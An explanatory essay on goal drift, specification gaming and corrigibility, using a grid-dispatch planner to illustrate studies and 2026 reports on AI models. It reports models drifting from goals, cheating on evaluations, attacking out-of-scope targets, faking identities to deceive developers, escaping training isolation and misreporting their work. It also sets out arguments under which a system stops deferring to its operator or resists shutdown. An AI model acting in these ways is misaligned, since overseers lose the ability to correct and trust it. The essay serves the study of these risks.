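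Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, and ψ the share of its final portfolio still in stocks left over from the temporary goal. With b for a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal, and e for the test run,

drift through action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b).

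An agent that puts 80% of its money into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a drift through action of 0.2. Each test used 20 random seeds.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores for drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal. The more capable models drifted more with the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Emails that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example towards struggling pension funds, were more effective at causing drift than blunt demands.

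It is debatable how much of this was a failure. A human fund manager who received a stream of such emails might reasonably wonder whether the instructions still applied. But the manager would then ask, whereas these agents changed the investments without asking. A planner that receives a complaint from an angry factory owner should likewise pass it on to the dispatcher, who may know that the factory has its own generator.

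A stronger prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only one and that it should completely ignore the other, reduced drift for every model and both goals. It was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 quarters.

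Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent new money almost perfectly after the switch but increasingly failed to sell what it already held. A dispatcher could easily miss the same problem on the grid. Every new plan after the lull might protect the hospitals, while the planner leaves in place a cost-saving arrangement from three hours earlier that has drained the hospitals' reserve battery.

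### Why agents drift

Arike and colleagues tried to separate the length of the record from its contents. When they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower for nearly all models. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, drift rose with the number of nonsensical examples. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, and much less because the original instruction is far away. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the underlying correlations were not statistically significant.

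They also swapped records between models. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's record, it drifted from its goal through action for the first time. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they suggested an experiment that a later team ran on newer models.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with a different score, which looks at what the agent holds at a given moment:

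drift = 0.5 − 0.5·(A − M)/T,

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T the total budget. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is complete drift, and an agent that corrects itself can return to 0.

Under direct pressure for 30 quarters, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before answering resisted it better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal and then pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

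Taking over after a change of goal was harder. After a 16-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. In one transcript, from a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B named two holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because nobody had explicitly ordered it to sell.

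These results matter for a grid company that installs a stronger planner halfway through a storm and lets it read the old planner's log. The new planner might have handled the whole night well by itself and still continue the old one's mistakes. The size of the risk is uncertain, though, because all the takeovers in the pressure test continued a single GPT-4o mini run. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, with five seeds per test, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the pressure favoured the sickest. There, most of the newer models recovered fully after a takeover. (The example is also a reminder that good anchoring doesn't make a goal good. Most people would prefer this agent to drift.)

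### Changing the goal, and whose instructions count

An operator in control can both set the goal and change it. Menon and colleagues tested this by giving a model the profit goal for 15 quarters, then rewriting its system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, although the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The test was rather unfair, because the models received no message announcing the change. A dispatcher who rewrites the rules should probably also tell the planner, in the conversation, that the old rules no longer apply.

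Among the eight models and variants that Menon and colleagues tested, the strength of a model's *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking in which the system prompt takes precedence over later user messages, was a poor predictor of how well the model resisted drift. To measure this hierarchy, they put the profit goal in the system prompt and then added a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had drifted badly after takeovers. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several tests.

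It might not be desirable for a dispatcher's planning system to always follow its system prompt. If the company's engineers write the prompt and the dispatcher types requests during the shift, a planner that always puts the prompt first could disregard requests from the dispatcher, who has formal authority over that shift's decisions. The engineers therefore have to specify in the prompt which goals the dispatcher may change.

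### Does better reasoning help?

In much of this evidence, stronger models kept to their goals better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held its goal for longer than GPT-4o mini, models a year or so newer were unaffected by pressure that had swayed both, and reasoning versions often did better than standard ones. A better reasoner should also make fewer mistakes about what an operator means. A system would need little intelligence to infer that a dispatcher who says "customers" doesn't want holiday flats to come before a hospital.

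But the agents that identified the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks show that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. Reasoning can also help a system with *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal terms of a task, or the test that measures success, while defeating the task's purpose. Suppose the company accepts any plan that its simulator approves, and the simulator treats a line with a missing reading as carrying no load. A strong planner might discover, as a weak one would not, that the quickest way to clear an overload in the simulator is to switch off the line's meter, which leaves the real line overloaded.

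METR ran into the problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. The result was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the higher figure shouldn't be taken literally. Still, the way METR counted cheating changed the result more than twentyfold. A grid company that judged a planner only by its success rate might likewise mistake gaming for skill.

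The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read OpenAI's safety documentation as showing that the same model, Sol, was too willing to override users' restrictions and misreported its work. Better reasoning therefore seems to help most with misstatement and drift, where the difficulty is understanding or remembering the goal. It helps less, and may do harm, when the system understands the goal or limit and has found a way around it.

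### Consistent errors and incoherent ones

When a planner does go wrong, the dispatcher would like to know whether it will go wrong in the same way next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of more capable models look like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like confusion. They split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

If a planner runs thirty times on the same emergency, its error is all bias when it opens the same wrong breaker every time, and mostly variance when it opens a different wrong breaker each time. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

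Incoherence can rise while a system improves. Suppose an old planner has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, which makes its incoherence 50%. Its replacement has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04. Total error falls by three quarters, but incoherence rises to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, and collected at least 30 answers per question in most tests. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were also more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones, so the pattern is not only a result of harder questions taking longer.

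Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so they seemed to learn the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

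Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. This is plausible for long, difficult tasks like those they tested, but it doesn't extend easily to misstatement or overstepping. They believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective, and they worry that where such flaws exist, consistent error would become the main kind of failure as models improve. The study also doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all but one, which suggests that an unusually long answer is often a sign that the model is having difficulty.

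The distinction is useful to a dispatcher because incoherent errors are easier to reduce. Averaging several answers to the same question cuts variance in proportion to their number, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with groups of up to 32, but leaves bias unchanged. Physical actions such as opening a breaker can't be averaged, but a planner could draw up nine plans before anyone acts, and wide disagreement among them would be a good reason to look closely. Nine identical plans would be less reassuring, since a planner that has mislearned its goal would make the same error in each one.

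### Staying within the authorised scope

The clearest recent case of a system overstepping is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. It was due in October 2026, but OpenAI shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She said it also fell short in how it told users about its work.

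Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. A grid company would face a similar trade-off. A dispatcher wants a planner that looks for another route when a breaker jams, but in doing so the planner may enter a neighbouring company's control system without permission.

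The evidence on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

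The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets after instructions had stated that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope, then proceeded on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

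AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra's awareness that it was in a simulation may have affected the results. The two tests' results are still compatible if a model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation without learning the general rule. The newsletter Transformer quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that a fall from a high rate to almost zero looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI suppressing specific behaviours and leaving their cause in place. He may be wrong about the cause, but a score of 0% on one test is still weak evidence of how a model will behave on a different one.

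AISI's figures also complicate the industrial-accident picture, because behaviour that is erratic across runs can still be determined within a single run. Astra attacked in fewer than a third of runs, but within a run it could be quite purposeful, for example creating fake identities to deceive developers.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their access to the internet. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The release is therefore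 not good evidence that OpenAI has solved the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. One of those problems was inaccurate reporting, and the new model seems worse at this than the one released in September. Such omissions matter to operators because a dispatcher who reads that a plan succeeded also needs to know if a breaker didn't respond.

### What the operator and the company can do

Wording the goal more firmly reduced drift under pressure, and sometimes a single sentence is enough. When Menon and colleagues explicitly told the agent to also sell old investments that no longer fit, GPT-5-mini went from following its goal imperfectly after a takeover to following it consistently, though most other models improved little or not at all. Repeating the goal every hour may help less than expected if imitation of past behaviour causes more drift than distance from the instruction does.

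Firm wording also has a drawback, because the prompts that worked best told agents to ignore everything except one goal. A dispatcher who ordered the planner to keep hospitals supplied and ignore all else might prevent drift but misstate the intended goal, and the planner might then cut off the water works, for example. No wording will reliably correct a goal that the planner mislearned. To correct one, the company needs to test the planner on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different decisions, such as a hospital in the suburbs, and ask the developers to retrain it if it fails.

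**Limiting permissions.** Telling a system its scope is worthwhile, but AISI's results show that a strong model may not respect it. Restricting what the system can reach is more dependable. For example, the company could give the planner login details that work only for breakers in the dispatcher's own district. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies heavily on such restrictions in training, with limited privileges, isolated virtual machines and no live internet access.

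Restrictions can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was meant to stay offline during training used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That would be a long time on a grid where a line can overload in twenty minutes. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. Permissions also don't prevent harm within the permitted scope. A planner could reconnect the holiday flats first using only the breakers it is allowed to control. A limit that is too tight, meanwhile, may rule out the only remedy for a rare emergency.

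If agents drift from the operator's goals by imitating their own record, the operator can remove the record. After a lull, the dispatcher could start a new session with the original goal, the current state of the grid and a list of temporary measures still in force. The experiments on swapped and inherited records support this indirectly. Menon and colleagues recommend closely monitoring the record when several agents work on one long task.

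The fresh planner will lack whatever the old one learned during the night, such as which breaker tends to stick. If the old planner writes the handover, it may include its new priorities along with the facts, so it is better for the dispatcher to write the goal and take the state of the grid from instruments. Starting afresh does not fix misstatement or mislearning, because the new session begins with the same wording of the goal and the same training.

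**Clarifying questions.** A planner can send the dispatcher a question when it is uncertain what an instruction means. As with checking a plan, this is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the time it takes. Suppose misreading "essential customers" would do harm equivalent to losing 60 minutes' work, and a question takes one minute. If the planner estimates a 10% chance of a misreading, the expected loss is six minutes, so it should send the question. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so it should carry on without one.

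The weakness of this approach is that the planner estimates the probability itself. A planner that has learned the wrong goal may be confident and never ask. Part of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it went ahead in cases where OpenAI thought it should have checked. To avoid depending on the planner's confidence, the company can require the planner to ask before any action that is irreversible or outside a listed scope. If too many actions require a question, dispatchers will start approving requests by habit, as many users of coding agents may already do. The planner can ask about the meaning of the goal earlier. On the afternoon before a storm, it could go through the dispatcher's instructions and ask whether a dialysis centre counts as a hospital, while there is still time to think about the answer.

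## Whether a better reasoner still accepts correction

A planner that sends the dispatcher questions is useful only if it also accepts the answers, including "stop". A system defers when it lets the operator correct or stop it even though it could proceed. A planner that can't move a breaker without the dispatcher's key isn't deferring, because it couldn't proceed without the key. A corrigible system has a lasting disposition to defer.

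A system can resist a stop command without having a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A planner whose goal is to keep every line within its limit can't achieve that once the dispatcher switches it off, so a good enough search for plans may find some that keep the planner running. In some tests, AI models have resisted attempts to stop them.

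### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their game has two players, a human and a robot (which can be any AI system). The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's sole aim is to get the human the highest value it can, and it has three options:

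- It can act immediately, bypassing the human, which is worth E[U], the average value of the action.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by showing the human the proposed action and waiting. A rational human approves if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. The average is strictly greater than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

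Suppose a planner is 70% confident that a switching plan is worth +10 to the dispatcher, and the plan is worth −10 otherwise. The expected value of acting is 7 − 3 = 4. The expected value of deferring is 7, because the dispatcher stops the bad plans. If the planner's confidence rises to 95%, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5. The benefit of deferring shrinks from 3 to 0.5, but some remains as long as the planner has any doubt.

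This result requires the human's decision to depend on U, because deferring helps the robot only when that decision contains information about whether the action is good. If the off switch were triggered at random, deferring would never beat the better of the robot's other two options.

### An operator who makes mistakes

Real dispatchers sometimes approve bad plans and stop good ones. Let p be the probability that the plan is worth +10 (otherwise it is worth −10), and let e be the probability that the dispatcher makes the wrong decision, whichever kind of plan it is. Then

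value of deferring = 10·p·(1 − e) − 10·(1 − p)·e = 10(p − e)

value of acting = 10·p − 10·(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

Suppose a planner believes its proposed action is right with probability p, and the dispatcher who reviews it errs with probability e. When p is at least one half, the planner's best alternative to deferring is to act, and deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p. When p is less than one half, its best alternative is to switch itself off, and deferring is better only if e is below p. In both cases, the planner gains from deferring only if the dispatcher makes fewer mistakes than the planner would by following its own best guess.

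| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the dispatcher errs 10% of the time | Deferring is better if the dispatcher errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

The threshold also depends on how much harm a bad plan would do. If that harm is 100 instead of 10, a planner that is 95% confident should defer to a dispatcher who errs up to about 34% of the time. A planner that estimated harm well would therefore keep deferring on dangerous plans after it had stopped deferring on routine ones.

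The kind of mistake the operator makes also matters. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the machine's choice between acting and deferring to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the operator decides correctly in each case. Acting is better than deferring if the expected value of the good actions the operator would wrongly stop exceeds the expected harm of the bad actions the operator would rightly stop.

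Suppose the planner is 95% confident that its plan is good. A good plan gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, and the dispatcher approves every good plan but catches only half of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 9.25, compared with 9 for acting, because the dispatcher stops some bad plans and the planner would have carried out the missed ones anyway. If the dispatcher also stops one good plan in twenty, deferring is worth only about 8.8. A dispatcher who approves everything removes the planner's reason to defer, because deferring is then worth exactly as much as acting and even the slightest harm from waiting would favour acting.

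Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that this human approves is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more random decisions. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of deferring is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's approval responds to the value of the action. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human's interventions were random. The paper's example of a case where the second term is larger is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

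Developers can't solve the problem just by making a system less certain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. For example, a planner with forty workable plans can't pick a good one to propose if it has no idea which the dispatcher would prefer.

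### What greater capability changes

If better reasoning raises p while the operator's error rate stays the same, the system will eventually have no reason to defer. This is a bad sign for stable control, which has to last as the machine improves and the operator doesn't. But the conclusion depends on several assumptions.

Better reasoning raises p, the probability that the operator would want the plan. A planner that models power flows more accurately can predict with more confidence that its plan will relieve the line. But it may be no better at predicting whether the dispatcher would rather cut power to the industrial estate or to the water works. Its incentive to defer could therefore disappear much earlier for technical questions than for questions of priority.

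The planner also relies on its own estimate of p. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance that its plan is good when only 70% of such plans are, and the dispatcher errs 10% of the time. The planner acts and earns 4 on average, when deferring would have earned 6. An observer can't tell an overconfident planner from an excellent one by its behavior, at least until the results come in.

The dispatcher's error rate may change too, depending partly on whether the planner uses its extra ability to make plans easier to check. In the simple formula, the dispatcher is equally likely to err on good and bad plans. But if both read the same faulty meter, the dispatcher will tend to approve the plans the planner got wrong, which makes deferring to the dispatcher less valuable.

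The most important assumption is that the system aims to do what is good for the operator. A planner accidentally trained to minimise alarms would gain nothing by deferring to a dispatcher who cares about hospitals. The theorem describes the incentives of an ideal system with the right aim. It isn't evidence that any existing system has that aim, or that agents built on language models decide by this kind of calculation.

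In the game, proceeding without approval and disabling the off switch are also the same move. A real planner could carry out routine switching without waiting for approval and still stop when told, which is how the veto system should work. But a confident planner has similar reasons to avoid waiting for approval and to avoid obeying a late stop command, because the operator may be wrong in either case.

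By the game's measure, a planner that stops deferring at the right moment serves its operator better. However, the game has a single round and a fixed U. Operator control includes being able to change the goal, and a planner that has learned to discount the dispatcher's interventions may also discount an attempt to change the goal.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system may do best by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational human.

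In their main example, an assistant has obtained some code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
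| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should approve. This policy has an expected payoff of 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about code for version 2.0. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is for version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to 1.75.

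Garber and colleagues prove that a system can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to the human's, and never needs to defer if the human's information adds nothing to its own. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the system defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. If the person knows the full number, the assistant should ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. They leave open how often such cases occur outside constructed examples.

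A fall in the number of questions is therefore weak evidence that a planner has become less corrigible, because it may have learned which questions are worth the dispatcher's time. Its response when the dispatcher interrupts it unprompted would be better evidence.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot learns what the human wants. The human sends examples of preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot estimates the human's utility from them, then acts, does nothing or defers. Deferring is always optimal if the robot is uncertain and the human is rational, and never optimal if the robot is certain and the human is fallible. If the robot is uncertain and the human is fallible, whether deferring is optimal depends on how uncertain the robot is and how fallible the human is.

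Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Three others represented their remaining uncertainty, each with a different method. All three deferred in some cases, and they made similar decisions. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. This is good advice within the game, but a system can also represent its uncertainty inaccurately.

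They also examined what happens when communication carries a penalty. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because asking takes time and can't change its decision. A grid company that penalises its planner for every message to the dispatcher would train it not to ask.

### Obedience when the system's model is wrong

The planner must also decide how to treat a direct order that seems mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from someone whose preferences it doesn't know. The robot can follow each order, or it can infer the person's preferences from all the orders so far and do what seems best by those preferences. The paper measures the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its autonomy advantage (the extra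 value it gains over always obeying).

A robot does best by always obeying a person who never errs. If the person errs sometimes, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by occasionally disobeying. As the robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. In the long run, it gains most from disobeying the people who make the most mistakes.

This changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, a robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

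Suppose the planner's model of the dispatcher includes only two concerns, cost and continuity of supply. The dispatcher orders it to leave a line disconnected because a repair crew is working there. The order costs money and reduces supply, so no combination of the two concerns could explain it. The planner treats the order as a mistake and reconnects the line, killing the crew. The planner may be entirely rational given its model, and a better reasoner with the same model would reach the same conclusion faster.

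Milli and colleagues propose a test for this problem. For an initial period (ten orders in their simulation), the robot obeys everything and checks whether its model could have explained each order. If the model can't explain too many of them, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were. But a concern that comes up only once a year, such as a crew on the line, could easily be absent from the first ten orders. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, and eventually learn to judge which orders to follow.

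### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the operator's decision is useful to the system because it gives the system information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. With p at 0.7, deferring to a dispatcher who errs 10% of the time is worth 6. If the planner could shut the dispatcher out, study years of past decisions and then separate good plans from bad with a 2% error rate, doing so would be worth 10(0.7 − 0.02), or 6.8.

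The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised the general version of this objection, which it calls "fully updated deference", against Russell's research group at Berkeley. A system that is uncertain about what people want can learn by observing them, but it has less left to learn after each observation. Eventually it either works out what they want or has doubts that no further evidence can settle, in which case it acts on its average estimate. Either way, it learns nothing new from a stop command. A system that foresees this may also resist being stopped earlier, so that it can act on its better estimate later.

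*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that supposedly optimises human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI may have a reason to listen to people until it learns the colour, but nothing they do will change its plan to make paperclips, because it has no doubt about that part.

A system that has correctly learned what its operator wants may do little harm by refusing to defer, but the danger is that it becomes certain of something false. A planner whose model omits crew safety could observe the dispatcher for ten years and only become more certain of its mistaken estimates. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can design a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with enough data. Some defenders of the uncertainty approach expect a sufficiently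 good learner to serve people at least as well as their corrections could, in which case losing its deference wouldn't matter. They may be right about an ideal learner, but an operator has no obvious way to tell one from a system that is confidently wrong.

The objection has limits because a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly could still lack some key fact, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. For example, a dispatcher may have just learned by phone that a crew has moved to another substation. Garber and colleagues' result implies that the planner can do without the dispatcher only if it has all of the dispatcher's relevant information. An operator can also form new goals, which records of old decisions may not predict.

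### Making correction a goal in itself

Deference that depends on uncertainty may disappear as the system learns. One alternative is to make the system value correction for its own sake. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out what this would require in *Corrigibility*. The system should tolerate or assist attempts to shut it down, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair safety measures or at least report when they break, and preserve these dispositions in any new systems it builds.

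Soares and colleagues looked for a way to modify a system's utility function so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could do was make the system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Indifference is fragile because it gives the system no reason to keep the switch working. If a loose cable disconnected a dispatcher's stop button, an indifferent system would have no reason to report it.

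Wängberg and colleagues list two other approaches. Developers could prevent a system from learning that anyone can shut it down, though a strong reasoner might work this out from ordinary evidence. They could also make the system prefer being off, but then it would switch itself off as soon as it became able to do damage. That would be safe but of little use to operators who need the system during a storm.

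Formal proposals from 2025 and 2026 tend to separate correction from the task. Some give the system several utility functions instead of one, scoring deference separately from task performance and ranking it higher. Others make corrigibility the system's only goal, so that it does useful work only because the operator asks for it. In the earlier example, if overriding the dispatcher carried a penalty of 1,000 and no plan could gain more than 10, acting against a stop command would never be worthwhile, whatever the values of p and e. This answers the objection about fully updated deference, since learning more about the dispatcher's preferences would not reduce the penalty.

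A planner that accepts mistaken corrections loses some good plans. If 99% of plans are good and the dispatcher errs 10% of the time, a planner that always defers does worse than one that always acts, by an average of 0.9 per decision. In return, deferring protects the operator if the planner's confidence is badly misplaced. If only 30% of its plans were really good, deferring would gain 6 per decision, so deferring is better on average when the chance of such a failure is above 13%. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10, that threshold falls to about one in 700. The argument for unconditional deference is therefore much stronger where mistakes are catastrophic than where they are annoying.

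These proposals also need to define what counts as overriding the operator, because a planner could obey every stop command but always schedule the irreversible steps first. A proof that an ideal agent with certain utility functions is corrigible doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

According to *The limits of corrigibility*, strong corrigibility requires working out human values in all but a few simple cases, and this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. For example, a dispatcher might press stop when the planner is halfway through switching a hospital from one power line to another, and freezing at that moment could leave the hospital without power. To respond well, the planner has to know whether "stop" means to halt immediately, finish the transfer or return to the previous state. The dispatcher could specify this in advance for common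 switching sequences, but not for every decision a general-purpose agent might face. This is less of a problem for a modest version of corrigibility, in which the system does something predictable when stopped and leaves the operator to deal with the consequences.

### The claim of a broad basin of attraction

Developers may not need perfect corrigibility if an approximately corrigible system would help them improve it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process moves towards the same end state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

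*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes an argument that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences, so if its preferences are a distorted version of the overseer's, the distortion will probably persist or get worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if it still understands them imperfectly. For example, suppose a planner slightly undervalues hospitals. If it wants to preserve its own goals, it would pass the error on to its replacement, but if it is corrigible, it would help the dispatcher find and remove the error.

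The claim has at least four premises. The system must already be corrigible enough to help. Someone must be able to detect its remaining flaws. Each correction must remove more flaws than it introduces. Its disposition to accept correction must persist as it becomes more capable.

A planner must accept correction to improve, but acceptance does not guarantee improvement, because the size of each correction's effect also matters. Suppose a planner starts with 20 flaws, and each revision removes half of the existing flaws and adds two new ones. The number of flaws falls to 12, then 8, then 6, and approaches 4. If the flaws are hard to find, so that each revision removes only 5% of them and still adds two, the number rises to 21, then almost 22, and approaches 40. Both planners might accept every correction offered.

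*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) describes the basin as an abstract way to think about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its problems and fix them. Corrigibility is needed because a system without it would have incentives to interfere with this process. On this description, a system becomes more corrigible only through the engineers' ability to find and understand its flaws, and that ability may decline as the system becomes harder to follow.

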